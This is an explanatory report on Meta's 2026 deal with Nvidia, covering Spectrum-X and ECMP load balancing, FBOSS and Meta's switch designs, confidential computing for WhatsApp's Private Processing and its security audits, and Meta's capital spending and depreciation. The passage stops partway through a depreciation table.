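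Large networks have several equally short routes between any two machines. An ordinary Ethernet switch chooses among them by equal-cost multipath routing, or ECMP. It runs the addresses and port numbers in each packet's header through a hash function, which produces an effectively random number. The switch uses that number to pick a link. All the packets in a flow, meaning one continuous transfer between two machines, have the same addresses and port numbers, so they take the same link, however busy it is, and arrive in order.

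ECMP works well for web traffic, where millions of small flows spread roughly evenly across the available paths. AI training produces a few very large flows, which are much more likely to be spread unevenly by chance, overloading some paths.

Suppose eight GPUs each start one large flow, and a switch has eight links, each just fast enough for one flow. The probability that every flow gets its own link is:

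8! ÷ 8^8 = 40,320 ÷ 16,777,216 ≈ 0.24%

A particular link stays idle if all eight flows miss it, which has a probability of (7/8)^8, or about 34%, so on average 2.75 of the eight links carry nothing. The busiest link carries 2.6 flows on average, and half the time it carries three or more. If the flows are the same size and share links equally, the exchange takes about 2.6 times as long as it would with one flow per link.

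Web traffic often pauses, so a network can move a flow to another link during a pause without delivering its packets out of order. *Load Balancing for AI Training Workloads* (2025) points out that most AI traffic has no such pauses, so two flows that start on the same link stay there.

One remedy is to split each transfer into smaller flows. With 16 flows for each of the eight transfers, the busiest link carries only about 1.4 times its fair share. Meta used this kind of method in its earlier Ethernet training clusters, along with software that planned routes centrally.

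### How Spectrum-X moves data

Spectrum-X chooses a route for each packet instead of each flow. Khashab, Gran Alcoz and colleagues (2026), in *NVIDIA Spectrum-X*, a paper by Nvidia engineers, describe the version for Blackwell Ultra GPUs. Its 800-gigabit network cards, which Nvidia calls SuperNICs, have four 200-gigabit connections. Each leads to a separate set of switches, called a plane. A transfer works as follows:

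1. The sending card chooses a plane for each packet. It keeps a separate estimate of how fast each plane can carry data to that destination, excludes any plane that is congested or broken, and picks the one with the shortest queue in the card.
2. The switch chooses a link. It compares the queues on all the links that lead to the destination and uses one of the shortest. The next packet of the same flow may take a different link.
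3. The receiving card puts the data in order. Packets now arrive out of sequence, but the card doesn't store and sort them. It writes the contents of each packet directly to the right place in memory, then reports finished transfers to the software in the correct order.
4. If congestion persists, the senders slow down. Sending cards measure delays with small probe packets, and switches mark passing packets when their queues keep growing in spite of the spreading.

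The last step is necessary because spreading data across routes can't solve every kind of congestion. If many GPUs send data to the same GPU, all of it has to pass through that GPU's connection, whatever route it took.

Switches have to make these choices in hardware because information about queues goes out of date quickly. In Nvidia's example of a switch with 256 outgoing links, queues stay short if the information is 100 nanoseconds old. They are almost five times as long if it is one microsecond old, and at 2.5 microseconds the choices are practically random.

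Spectrum-X is also designed never to drop a packet. When a device's buffer is nearly full, it sends a pause signal to the device sending it data. These pauses can spread backward through the network and block unrelated traffic. Nvidia accepts that risk because a card can't easily distinguish a lost packet from a late one once packets arrive out of order. Khashab and colleagues reported no widespread "storms" of pauses in more than two years of operation on the largest AI clusters.

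Broken links are a bigger concern as clusters grow. Faulty switches and cables interrupted Meta's Llama 3 training run about once every 37 hours, based on figures in IETF's *SRv6 for AI Backends* (2026). At the same rate per GPU, these faults would interrupt a cluster of 100,000 GPUs about every six hours.

With multiple planes, a card can lose one connection and keep working. When Khashab and colleagues cut one of a card's four connections, the card moved its traffic to the other three in under 3 milliseconds. A software method took 1.08 seconds, and a card with only one plane lost its connection altogether.

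### The 95% claim

Nvidia's best-known claim for Spectrum-X is that it achieves 95% data throughput, compared with about 60% for standard Ethernet. Nvidia says the 95% comes from Colossus, a supercomputer that xAI built with Nvidia's GPUs and network. Nvidia repeated both figures in its October 2025 announcement about Meta but gave no test conditions for the 60%, so the figures are not a side-by-side test of two networks.

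Still, 60% is a plausible result for plain ECMP. In the example with eight flows, 66% of the links are in use on average, and the share falls toward 63% as flows and links increase together. *SeqBalance* (2024) also gives 60% of maximum throughput for ECMP, but it cites another source for the number, so it isn't independent confirmation. Nvidia's newer claim of "up to 1.6x higher AI networking performance" may be the same comparison expressed as a ratio, since 95 divided by 60 is 1.58.

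In a much more detailed account, Khashab and colleagues compared Spectrum-X with Ethernet that used plain ECMP and DCQCN, a common method for slowing down senders.

| Test | Standard Ethernet | Spectrum-X |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Speed between pairs of GPUs under full load | Median of 300 gigabits a second; some pairs at 25 | At least 377 gigabits a second for 99% of pairs |
| All GPUs exchange data with one another | 43 gigabytes a second | 49.3 gigabytes a second |
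| The same kind of exchange beside a larger one | Under 11 gigabytes a second | Almost no loss of speed |
| One training step of the DeepSeek-V3 model | 735 milliseconds | 667 milliseconds |
| The same step with heavy background traffic | 1,180 milliseconds | 668 milliseconds |

Nvidia's engineers tested pairs of GPUs across 64 servers with H100-generation GPUs, arranging the pairs so that all traffic had to cross the upper layer of switches. The maximum usable speed was about 385 gigabits a second. Standard Ethernet's median was 78% of that, but its slowest pairs got less than 7%, and in a real collective operation all the other GPUs would have to wait for them. This gap between the median and the slowest pairs also explains how Nvidia's results can differ so much. In early tests on its Israel-1 system, Nvidia reported more than four times the effective bandwidth of traditional Ethernet,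 but in the later test between pairs, the gain at the median was about a quarter.

The training result is more relevant to Meta. Without other traffic, each training step took 10% longer on standard Ethernet. That gap is much smaller than the one between 95% and 60% because computing takes up part of each step. But if the 10% held for 100,000 GPUs, Meta would need 10,000 more to make up the difference, which would cost over $500 million at Morgan Stanley's price for GB300 racks.

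It is unclear whether the 10% holds at that scale, because the training test used only 16 servers with 64 GPUs. A bigger cluster has more places for flows to collide, which could make the gain larger. But Meta wasn't running plain ECMP with DCQCN. Its engineers had found DCQCN hard to tune and had designed a system in which the receiver controls when data may be sent. Meta's gain over its own earlier network may therefore be smaller than in Nvidia's tests.

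Nvidia's paper also doesn't compare Spectrum-X with Broadcom's latest chips, though Meta has to choose between them. Broadcom's Tomahawk 6 has its own load balancing for AI traffic. According to All About Circuits, operators of traditional data centers often keep switches below 70% utilization to limit congestion, while AI networks have to exceed 90%. Low throughput on older networks is therefore partly deliberate.

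Independent studies support Nvidia's criticism of ECMP but also suggest there are other solutions. *RDMACell* (Yang, Hua and colleagues, 2026) tested a method that runs on servers and needs no special switches. In a simulated network at 80% load, it cut the completion time of the slowest 1% of flows by 44% compared with ECMP, about as good as leading methods that run inside the network. *REPS* (2024) reports that spreading packets from the network card beat other load-balancing methods in large simulations. Ultra Ethernet, an open industry standard, cites REPS as a reference method. Neither study measured Nvidia's hardware.

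### FBOSS

A switch contains a switching chip, which forwards packets, and a small ordinary computer that controls the chip. Many companies buy the hardware and the control software together. Meta writes its own control software, FBOSS, so it can run switches from several makers in the same way.

When a cable fails, FBOSS removes that link from the list of routes and sends the change to the chip through the Switch Abstraction Interface (SAI), a common set of commands for switching chips. The chip maker's software translates the commands into settings for that chip. FBOSS doesn't handle individual packets because that would be far too slow. Even Meta's 2021 generation of switches could forward 10.6 billion packets a second, according to Meta's *OCP Summit 2021* (2021).

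FBOSS originally used each chip maker's own interface, but Meta adapted it to SAI in 2021, according to SiliconANGLE (2021). SAI comes from the Open Compute Project, an industry group that shares data center designs and that Meta co-founded in 2011. With SAI, Meta can add a new chip without rewriting the parts of FBOSS that manage routes.

This made Nvidia's chip much easier to add. Meta had already designed a switch called Minipack3 around a Broadcom chip (Meta, 2025). It kept the same system design, replaced the chip with Nvidia's Spectrum-4 and named the result Minipack3N. The Taiwanese company Accton manufactures it.

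Nvidia's software still had to support the SAI commands that FBOSS uses, and Meta and its suppliers extended SAI for features such as adaptive routing, which chooses a link for each packet. Presumably engineers also had to tune the new chip. The method for choosing links is built into the chip, so two chips given the same command to turn on adaptive routing can spread packets differently.

### Meta's switches from 2021 to 2026

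Nvidia announced the FBOSS work on October 13, 2025, and wrote that Meta and Oracle were "standardizing on Spectrum-X Ethernet switches". That day, Meta described Minipack3N as an addition to a range that already included Broadcom and Cisco chips. Meta's version seems more accurate, since a company that adds a third chip supplier isn't standardizing on one. In Nvidia's release, Gaya Nagarajan, Meta's vice president of networking engineering, mentioned Minipack3N and FBOSS but not Nvidia's network cards.

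In February 2026, the companies referred to the whole Spectrum-X platform, which by Nvidia's definition includes the cards. They named no switch models, so it is hard to tell how much of this was new equipment and how much was the October project described more broadly.

*Nvidia tackles AI factory scaling bottlenecks with open rack designs* (Dotson, October 2026) reports that Meta is adopting Spectrum-6, Nvidia's next switching chip, for a network that will connect directly to its Vera Rubin systems. Nvidia had listed CoreWeave, Microsoft, Nebius, Oracle's cloud, SpaceXAI and Tesla as the first Spectrum-6 customers, but not Meta.

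Meta put Nvidia's Spectrum-6 chip in a switch called IceCube. *OCP Summit 2026* (Sunkad and Baldonado, 2026) describes two versions of the switch, one with Spectrum-6 and one with Broadcom's Tomahawk 6C. Both run FBOSS and fit in IcePack, Meta's first liquid-cooled network rack. The table lists the main switches Meta has presented since 2021, with capacity in terabits per second.

| Switch | Year | Capacity | Switching chip |
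| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Minipack2 | 2021 | 25.6 | Broadcom Tomahawk 4 |
| Arista 7388X5 | 2021 | 25.6 | Broadcom Tomahawk 4 |
| Minipack3 | 2024 | 51.2 | Broadcom Tomahawk 5 |
| Cisco 8501 | 2024 | 51.2 | Cisco Silicon One G200 |
| Minipack3N | 2025 | 51.2 | Nvidia Spectrum-4 |
| IceCube | 2026 | 102.4 | Broadcom Tomahawk 6C or Nvidia Spectrum-6 |

Broadcom has supplied chips for every generation in the table and also helps Meta develop AI chips. Arista builds complete switches, often around Broadcom's chips. It developed the 7388X5 with Meta, and the switch can run either FBOSS or Arista's own operating system, EOS. Meta was one of Arista's two largest customers but did not use EOS, according to The Next Platform's *Getting Meta*.

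Meta designed Minipack3N, Accton builds it, and it runs Meta's software. Nvidia mainly contributes the switching chip and the software that directly controls that chip, so "Nvidia's switches" is a slightly misleading name for some of this equipment.

### Meta's AI network designs

Meta doesn't have a single AI network. It has developed several designs, which deal with collisions in different ways.

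The Disaggregated Scheduled Fabric (DSF) prevents congestion by scheduling traffic. The switch next to the sender keeps a separate queue for each destination and releases data only when the receiving side has room for it. The network spreads that data over its internal links and puts it back in order before delivery, so the servers can use standard network cards from several makers. Meta built DSF with Arista's 7700R4 switches (Meta, 2024), which use Broadcom chips. The switches next to the servers have 16 gigabytes of buffer memory. By October 2025, Meta had expanded DSF to connect up to 18,432 GPUs or other AI chips, enough to fill a data center building.

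For bigger clusters such as Prometheus, Meta designed the Non-Scheduled Fabric (NSF). It has three layers of switches with small buffers and relies on adaptive routing to avoid long queues. Data can leave without waiting for permission, which reduces delay. Small-buffer Ethernet switches are available from more than one chip maker. Meta introduced Minipack3N at the same time as NSF.

Meta's newest design, the Flattened Planar Fabric (FPF), uses planes, as Spectrum-X does. The benefit comes from simple arithmetic. In a network with two layers, each lower switch uses half its ports for GPUs and half for the upper layer. If the switches have *n* ports, the maximum size is:

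number of GPUs = n² ÷ 2

A 102.4-terabit switch has enough capacity for 128 ports at 800 gigabits a second, and a two-layer network of these switches would connect 8,192 GPUs. With each switch divided into 512 ports at 200 gigabits, two layers can connect 131,072 GPUs. Each GPU then needs to connect to four parallel networks, called planes, to get its full 800 gigabits. Without planes, a cluster of this size would need a third layer and about 1.7 times as many switches.

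Nvidia advertises this factor of 1.7 for Spectrum-X, but the saving comes from the network layout, and Broadcom's Tomahawk 6 chip has the same capacity. All About Circuits gives a matching figure for Tomahawk 6, reporting that three-layer networks need 67% more optical parts than two-layer ones. Meta should be able to get this saving from either version of IceCube.

Another set of switches connects buildings and sites to one another. This layer, which Meta calls backend aggregation, lets a single training job run across Prometheus's multiple buildings.

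### Can Meta avoid depending on Nvidia?

FBOSS gives Meta an alternative to Nvidia's switches. If Nvidia raised its prices or delivered late, Meta could order more of the Broadcom version of IceCube for its next cluster and run it with the same software. Replacing switches in a working cluster would be harder, because engineers would have to interrupt training, change the hardware and tune the network again.

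However, FBOSS doesn't run on network cards, and Spectrum-X needs suitable cards at both ends. Standard RoCE, the usual method for moving data directly between the memory of two machines over Ethernet, is designed for packets that arrive in order. If Meta connected a standard RoCE card to a Spectrum switch that spreads packets, the card would treat many of them as errors. Meta would have to turn off the spreading or use a card that accepts packets in any order. Nvidia's congestion control also depends on the card responding properly to delays and to marks from the switch.

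Meta's solution is MetaRoCE, a protocol it published in August 2026. It moves most of the work from the switches to the network cards, so almost any Ethernet switch will do. To choose a different path, a card changes one of the port numbers in the packet's header. An ordinary switch using ECMP then gets a different result from its hash function and picks a different link. This lets the cards avoid the collisions that ECMP otherwise causes.

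Also unlike Nvidia's approach, MetaRoCE doesn't use pause signals and accepts that switches will sometimes drop packets. The card gives the packets on each path their own number sequence. Packets on one path normally arrive in order, so a gap in the sequence means that one is missing, and the card sends it again.

Nvidia's engineers have some evidence against methods of this kind from a test by Khashab and colleagues, in which the card picked both the plane and the path by changing header values. With four exchanges running at once on 32 servers, the method's speed fluctuated between 55 and 80 gigabytes a second, while Spectrum-X reached about 92. But the method used combined congestion information for all the paths, whereas MetaRoCE tracks each path's delay and sending rate separately. That might avoid the problem, so the test doesn't settle which approach is better for Meta.

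Any card maker can use the MetaRoCE specification, software reference version and compliance tests, which Meta released through the Open Compute Project. The protocol is useful to Meta only if fast cards support it. NVIDIA wrote that its cards can run "other custom protocols" besides its own, but did not name MetaRoCE.

Nvidia does name an open protocol, Multipath Reliable Connection (MRC), that it developed with AMD, Broadcom, Intel, Microsoft and OpenAI, several of which make competing chips. MRC also spreads a single connection over many paths. OpenAI has used it for training on Blackwell systems, and Sachin Katti, OpenAI's head of industrial compute, called the deployment "very successful". This customer endorsement appears in Nvidia's own post without measurements, but it suggests that an open protocol can work on Nvidia's cards at large scale.

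The cards are hard to avoid mainly because Nvidia designs them as part of its GPU systems. The Vera Rubin platform, for example, includes ConnectX-9, the SuperNIC that works with Spectrum-6. If Meta buys Nvidia's standard racks, it will get Nvidia's cards even if it buys its switches from Broadcom. But Meta modifies some racks, as it did with Catalina, so it may have more choice than most customers.

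Meta has even less choice inside the rack, because FBOSS and MetaRoCE have no role in NVLink. Arista is working with partners including Meta, AMD and Broadcom on Ethernet designs that could replace such links (Cooney, 2026, *Arista steps up its Ethernet challenge to Nvidia’s AI scale-up networking fabric*). Meta already uses Ethernet for this purpose in racks of its own MTIA 300 chips, but the racks it buys from Nvidia still use NVLink.

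Meta hasn't disclosed how many IceCube switches will use each chip. If it buys many of both versions, its engineers will get regular experience with both, and it could shift orders at short notice. If nearly all of them use Spectrum-6, the Broadcom version would still help Meta negotiate prices, but changing suppliers suddenly would be riskier.

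## How is Nvidia hardware used to keep WhatsApp messages private?

Some WhatsApp features send messages to Nvidia GPUs in Meta's data centers, where an AI model summarizes them or drafts a reply. The GPUs run in a protected mode that should stop anyone, including Meta's engineers, from reading the text. Nvidia provides only part of the protection, since AMD makes the system's CPUs and Meta wrote much of the security software.

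WhatsApp uses end-to-end encryption, which means the sender's phone scrambles each message and only the phones in the conversation have the keys to unscramble it. Meta's servers can deliver messages without reading them, but they can't summarize them, because a language model needs the unencrypted text. Some methods can compute on encrypted data, but Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* calls them "expensive, esoteric techniques". A phone can run a small model, though Meta argues that phones aren't powerful enough for everything it wants to offer.

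Meta's solution is a system called Private Processing, which the company first described in Meta's *Building Private Processing for AI tools on WhatsApp* (2025).

### Confidential computing

Private Processing relies on confidential computing, in which a processor runs a program in an isolated area called a trusted execution environment. On an ordinary server, an administrator can use the hypervisor, the software that divides the server into virtual machines, to read all of their memory. AMD's SEV-SNP encrypts a virtual machine's memory with a key that the hypervisor never receives. The CPU decrypts the data only inside the chip and blocks the hypervisor from altering or rearranging the protected memory.

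Isolation alone isn't enough, because Meta could still install message-copying software in the protected area. The phone therefore checks what software is running there through a process called attestation. When the virtual machine starts, a small security processor in the AMD chip calculates a digest of the virtual machine's software, a short code that changes if any part of the software does. It then signs a report containing the digest with a key unique to that chip. AMD certifies the key, so the phone can check that the report came from a genuine AMD chip.

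The phone also needs a way to determine which digests to accept. Meta registers each release in a public log at Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, and WhatsApp accepts only software with Cloudflare's signature. Meta has promised to give the registered programs to eligible researchers, who could then find evidence of any version that copied messages. Meta keeps the AI models and their standing instructions private and logs only their digests.

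### Extending the protection to the GPU

AMD's encryption doesn't cover data in the GPU. Meta's technical paper *Private Processing for WhatsApp* (2025, last updated October 2026) describes how Nvidia's H100 GPUs protect that data. As the virtual machine starts, it requests a signed report on the GPU's firmware and settings and compares it with reference values from Nvidia. If they don't match, the virtual machine shuts down. Otherwise, Nvidia's driver and the GPU encrypt everything they send each other. The GPU also locks its debugging ports and some performance counters, which could otherwise reveal data.

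The H100 doesn't encrypt its own memory, however. Meta argues that this memory is hard to tap because it is very fast and sits in the same package as the processor.

NVLink is a bigger weakness, because the H100 generation can't encrypt it either. This didn't matter for the first version of message summaries. *Security and Privacy Assessment* (Bakos Lang, Bottinelli et al., 2025), an audit by the security firm NCC Group, found that the feature used a Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters, which fits easily on one H100. A model as large as Llama 3 405B would need eleven H100s, which would exchange unencrypted data derived from people's messages.

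Meta acknowledges that when a feature needs several GPUs, the data passing between them over NVLink could be intercepted. It says that NVLink's speed and the lack of commercial interception equipment offer some protection. Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs can encrypt NVLink traffic, and Meta is evaluating such hardware. Encrypted NVLink could be the 2026 partnership's most useful result for WhatsApp, since it would allow much larger models without this risk. But Meta's October paper still names the H100 as the system's GPU.

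### From the phone to the reply

Suppose someone taps a button to summarize the unread messages in a group chat. The request goes through these steps:

1. **Credential.** The app shows Meta that it is a genuine copy of WhatsApp and receives an anonymous token. Meta can later check that the token is valid, but not whom it was for.
2. **Relay.** The phone connects through Fastly, a separate company, which removes the phone's internet address. Fastly knows where the request came from but can't read it.
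3. **Choice of machine.** Meta's gateway checks the token and selects a confidential virtual machine. Because the gateway doesn't know who sent the request, Meta can't easily direct one person's messages to a machine it has tampered with.
4. **Attestation.** The phone sends a random number, and the virtual machine returns a signed report that includes it. The app checks the number, AMD's and Cloudflare's signatures, the security patch level and a list of withdrawn software. If any check fails, it sends no messages.
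5. **Encrypted session.** The phone and the virtual machine agree on keys that only they have. The signed report is tied to the virtual machine's own key, so another server can't simply take over the connection. The phone then sends the messages.
6. **Processing.** Software called the orchestrator passes the text to a language model on a GPU in another confidential virtual machine, after similar checks. A second model checks that the summary meets Meta's standards.
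7. **Reply and deletion.** The summary returns to the phone in encrypted form. The system doesn't write the messages to storage, and it discards the model's intermediate results.

For some features, the phone directly contacts the machine the gateway has selected. This can reveal the phone's internet address to Meta, but not the content of the messages. Meta then relies on choosing later machines at random and limiting retries to make it hard to target one person.

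Deleting everything after each answer makes long conversations require more computation. The phone must resend the whole history with each new question, and the GPUs can't reuse the key-value cache from the previous answer. If a chat grows by 500 tokens with each of ten requests, the GPUs process 27,500 tokens of history and questions in total, compared with 5,000 if they could keep the cache.

Web searches are an exception to the encryption. If a question needs current information, the model writes a search query and sends it as readable text to Meta's ordinary servers, which pass it to a search engine. Meta doesn't attach the user's identity to the queries, and it limits them to 100 characters each and five per prompt. A query that includes a person's name or a rare illness could still reveal a lot. Users can see the exact queries in the app and can turn searches off.

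Users can also turn on reports that list what WhatsApp sent to Private Processing and include the attestation data. The reports help researchers more than most users, because checking the signatures takes technical knowledge.

### The two audits

Meta hired two security firms, Trail of Bits and NCC Group, to examine the system in 2025. *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing Security Assessment with Fix Review* (Hess, Hussain et al., 2025) presents Trail of Bits' findings. NCC Group spent 115 person-days on its audit, which focused on message summaries. The table shows the status of each firm's findings at the end of its review.

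| Status | Trail of Bits | NCC Group |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fixed | 16 | 16 |
| Partly fixed | 4 | 0 |
| Not fixed, including accepted risks | 8 | 5 |
| Total | 28 | 21 |

Trail of Bits rated eight of its findings as high severity, including one that directly concerned Nvidia's GPUs. Meta had turned on the GPUs' confidential mode but wasn't checking their attestation reports, so an insider could have installed a device that imitated a protected GPU and recorded the data. Meta fixed this by adding the check that now runs before the service starts. Hess and colleagues recommended another review of GPU attestation once Meta had fully implemented it.

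Another serious flaw involved settings that the virtual machine loaded after the AMD chip had calculated the digest. A malicious insider could have used them to run extra code, and the phone would still have accepted the attestation. Meta now restricts what these settings can contain. In the original design, an attacker who broke into one protected machine could have reused its attestation report indefinitely on a fake server. The random number in step 4 prevents this.

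Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) says Meta patched the vulnerabilities that compromised WhatsApp's privacy model. This slightly overstates the fixes, because the firm's full report lists two of the high-severity issues as only partly fixed.

Phones could confirm that they had reached a genuine AMD chip, but not that the chip belonged to Meta. Someone who extracted the signing key from an AMD chip elsewhere might use it to make a fake server look legitimate. Meta now records its authorized chips in a public log, which helps outsiders spot chips already known to be compromised. The log doesn't show that the other chips are intact, so Meta plans a stronger check. Outsiders also can't rebuild the software from source code and confirm that they get the same program, so they have to analyze the finished program, which is much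 harder.

NCC Group's auditors found no sign in the code that the system kept user data after processing it. They also found that the hypervisor could have given the virtual machine extra network connections for sending private data out, and that an attacker could have kept using old software with known flaws. Meta fixed both problems. The auditors concluded that users still have to trust Meta not to hide malicious behavior in the parts that aren't open source, and not to collude with Cloudflare or Fastly.

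Users also have to trust the WhatsApp app, which runs the checks on their phones. Its source code isn't public, so outsiders would have to analyze the finished app to confirm that it runs them properly. But users already trust the same app to encrypt their messages.

### Limits of the hardware

The most serious published attacks require physical access to a server. According to Hess and colleagues, researchers have demonstrated inexpensive attacks on two older generations of AMD server chips by disturbing their power supply. On one generation, they extracted the key that signs attestation reports. A software update may not fully repair such a flaw. In 2025, the auditors knew of no similar attack on the next generation and recommended that Meta use only that generation or newer. Trail of Bits' 2026 article also mentions newer physical attacks on AMD's and Intel's technology.

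An attacker who controls the server may also be able to infer some of the protected data indirectly, from patterns in how a program uses the chip's shared caches. AMD's guarantees for SEV-SNP exclude some of these "side-channel" attacks, so Meta has to defend against them in its own software. Hess and colleagues warned that splitting messages into tokens might leak information this way, though they didn't test an attack. Meta left that issue unresolved and promised further work to harden the system.

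Bakos Lang and colleagues noted that AMD's and Nvidia's confidential computing technologies are fairly new and have "imperfect track records". But they thought physical attacks were unlikely if Meta verified the identity of its chips, because an attacker would need access to the building, custom tools and considerable skill.

That argument is less reassuring if the attacker is Meta, which owns the buildings and employs the engineers. In *AI and Secure Messaging Don't Mix*, a blog post about an article for the American Civil Liberties Union, the writer dkg argued that the promises of confidential cloud computing rest on "shaky foundations", especially against an adversary as powerful as Meta. dkg would rather run the AI on the user's own hardware. In *Secure Messaging and AI Remain In Conflict Despite the Promise of TEEs*, an article for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, Portnoy and Klosowski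 (2026) were also less concerned about AI that runs entirely on the phone.

In response, Meta restricts access to its data centers, monitors the servers for tampering and uses anonymous routing so that an attacker can't easily choose a victim. If a hardware flaw weakened the privacy guarantees and no fix was available soon, Meta would consider turning Private Processing off. Nvidia's main improvement is that Blackwell can encrypt the links that the H100 leaves exposed. That wouldn't solve the problems with AMD's chips, one of which runs the virtual machine that checks the GPU.

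Private Processing protects messages much better than an ordinary AI server does, especially against a curious employee or a hacker who breaks into the host machine. It is weaker than keeping messages on the phone, because its privacy depends on more companies and more hardware. Meta acknowledges that the system needs "different security guarantees" from end-to-end encryption.

### What February added, and where the system runs now

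Meta was using Nvidia Confidential Computing for WhatsApp well before the February 2026 announcement. Nvidia GPUs were part of the system when NCC Group examined it in the first half of 2025. The announcement mainly publicized this existing work, since it didn't add a WhatsApp feature or name a newer GPU for the system.

Private Processing began with message summaries and writing suggestions. On May 13, 2026, Meta started rolling out Incognito Chat, a private mode for talking to its AI assistant. Meta doesn't save these conversations, and the messages disappear by default, according to Reuters' *Meta to launch 'Incognito Chat' for private AI conversations on WhatsApp* (2026). *The Day the Provider Stopped Reading Your Chats* (2026) reports that the mode was text-only at launch. Because Incognito Chat is a separate mode, ordinary conversations with Meta AI presumably don't get the same protection.

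Meta also announced Side Chat, which would let users privately ask the assistant about an ongoing WhatsApp conversation. iClarified's *Meta Announces 'Incognito Chat' for Private AI Conversations on WhatsApp* (2026) reported that the feature was due later in 2026.

Meta also uses the system outside WhatsApp. Incognito Chat is part of the separate Meta AI app, and in September 2026 Meta announced that it was bringing Private Processing to its AI glasses (Pogorelec, 2026, *Meta locks itself out of user data on its AI glasses*). The glasses are too small to run large models. Some of their features also need to recall earlier conversations or moments, so the system can't delete everything after each request the way it does on WhatsApp. Instead, it encrypts the saved information with a key from the user before storing it on Meta's servers. When a feature needs that information, the user's device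 supplies the key to a protected machine that has passed attestation.

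## How does the deal fit into Meta's 2026 spending?

Meta expects capital expenditure of $135 billion to $145 billion in 2026, about twice as much as in 2025. Nvidia is probably receiving 30% to 50% of that, though Meta doesn't disclose what it pays each supplier. Meta's operations no longer bring in enough cash to cover the spending, so the company has borrowed, leased data centers and stopped buying back shares.

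### The forecast from January to October

Meta (2026) published its first forecast for the year on January 28, three weeks before the Nvidia announcement, and has revised it three times since.

| Date | Forecast for 2026 | Midpoint | Meta's reason |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| January 28 | $115 billion to $135 billion | $125 billion | Investment in its AI division, Meta Superintelligence Labs, and in its core business |
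| April 29 | $125 billion to $145 billion | $135 billion | Higher component prices and, to a lesser extent, data center costs for future years |
| July 29 | $130 billion to $145 billion | $137.5 billion | None in its announcement |
| October 21 | $135 billion to $145 billion | $140 billion | None in press reports |

Meta attributed most of the April increase to higher component prices, so some of the extra money won't buy more hardware. Meta didn't mention Nvidia when explaining either forecast. It was presumably already negotiating with Nvidia in January, so the deal was probably part of the original budget.

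In July, Meta described its new spending range as "narrowed". By October it had nine months of actual spending figures, which is probably why it could rule out the lowest part of the range.

In July, Meta raised the lower end of its 2026 spending estimate from $125 billion to $130 billion and left the upper end at $145 billion, where it had been since April. Some reports misread this range. The Straits Times' *Meta beats expectations but legal penalties hit profit amid AI race* (2026), an AFP article, reported that Meta had increased its estimate to $145 billion from $130 billion, which are the two ends of the new range.

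### Spending by quarter

The table compares Meta's 2026 spending with the same quarters of 2025. The fourth-quarter 2026 figure is what Meta would have to spend for its total to fall within its October range.

| Quarter | 2025 | 2026 | Increase |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First | $13.7 billion | $19.8 billion | 45% |
| Second | $17.0 billion | $31.1 billion | 83% |
| Third | $19.4 billion | $34.9 billion | 80% |
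| Fourth | $22.1 billion | $49.2 billion to $59.2 billion | 122% to 167% |
| Full year | $72.2 billion | $135 billion to $145 billion | 87% to 101% |

Meta spent $85.8 billion in the first nine months, so the calculation for the lower end is:

$135 billion − $85.8 billion = $49.2 billion

Meta's spending in the fourth quarter would therefore have to be 41% to 69% higher than in the third. If it only matched the third quarter, the total for the year would be about $121 billion, below even the April range.

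A jump of that size is possible, since spending rose 57% between the first quarter and the second. Meta has also been spending later than analysts expected. S&P Global (2026) attributed a low first quarter largely to the timing of AI infrastructure investments. In the third quarter, Meta spent $35 billion when investors had expected $41 billion, according to The Straits Times. Some of this delayed spending may fall in the fourth quarter, along with payments for Rubin hardware.

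Meta's balance sheet also suggests that it has received equipment it hasn't paid for. Its accounts payable, or what it owes suppliers, rose from $8.9 billion in December to $15.9 billion in June. Its cash flow statement shows none of that rise under day-to-day operations, so most of it is presumably for equipment and construction. Meta counts capital expenditure when it pays, so any unpaid equipment bills aren't yet in that figure. The rise would fit the longer payment terms Nvidia has offered some large customers, but Meta could equally owe the money to builders or other suppliers.

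### Servers, buildings and Nvidia's share

Meta doesn't break down its quarterly spending by type of asset. Its annual report lists the original cost of what it owns at the end of each year, and the yearly increase gives a rough idea of where the money went. The figures below come from edgar.tools' *Meta Platforms, Inc. PP&E Disclosure*, a copy of the table in that report.

| Asset | End of 2024 | End of 2025 | Increase |
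| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Servers and network assets | $68.4 billion | $98.0 billion | $29.6 billion |
| Construction in progress | $26.8 billion | $50.5 billion | $23.7 billion |
| Buildings | $47.1 billion | $55.6 billion | $8.5 billion |
| Land, leasehold improvements and other equipment | $17.0 billion | $21.4 billion | $4.4 billion |
| Assets on finance leases | $5.4 billion | $8.2 billion | $2.8 billion |

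Servers and network equipment made up 43% of the total increase. Meta reports them on a single line, so outsiders can't tell how much of the increase came from GPUs, web servers or switches. "Construction in progress" covers unfinished projects, which Meta moves to other lines once they are ready for use. Excluding unfinished projects and leases, servers and network equipment made up 70% of the increase. Meta also subtracts old servers when it retires them, so it bought more than the $29.6 billion increase.

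If the same shares applied to $140 billion in 2026, Meta would spend $60 billion to $98 billion on servers and network equipment from all suppliers.

Nvidia's revenue provides another estimate of its share of Meta's spending. Nvidia sold $212 billion of products in the two quarters from late April to late October. If Meta accounted for 9% to 15% of that, the range of outside estimates from February, it bought $19 billion to $32 billion of products from Nvidia. Meta's capital expenditure from April to September, nearly the same six months, was $66 billion, so Nvidia's share would be 29% to 48%. At that share, Meta would spend roughly $40 billion to $67 billion on Nvidia products over the full year. Even $67 billion would cover only about 40% of the $164 billion starting estimate for two million GPUs.

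The true share could easily fall outside this range. The February estimates may be out of date, and they may include GPUs that cloud companies buy and rent to Meta. That rent is an operating expense for Meta, not capital expenditure. Server makers also keep part of what Meta pays, and Meta's accounts don't separate spending on Nvidia's chips from spending on AMD's or Meta's own chips.

### Depreciation

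Depreciation is the part of a server's cost that Meta subtracts from each year's profit. With equal yearly amounts and no resale value at the end, the formula is:

yearly depreciation = purchase price ÷ assumed lifetime

Since the start of 2025, Meta has assumed that most of its servers and network equipment last 5.5 years. If it starts using a GB300 rack on July 1, 2026, and the rack cost $4 million, as Morgan Stanley estimates, the yearly depreciation charge is $4 million ÷ 5.5, or about $727,000. Meta pays the $4 million within months, but the charge reduces profit by about $364,000 in 2026, because the rack is in use for only half the year, and by the full $727,000 in each year from 2027 to 2031.

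A different lifetime changes the yearly charge but not the total. The last column shows the same calculation for $60 billion of servers, the lower estimate for 2026.

| Assumed lifetime | Yearly charge for one rack | Yearly charge for $60 billion of servers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3 years | $1.33 million | $20.0 billion |
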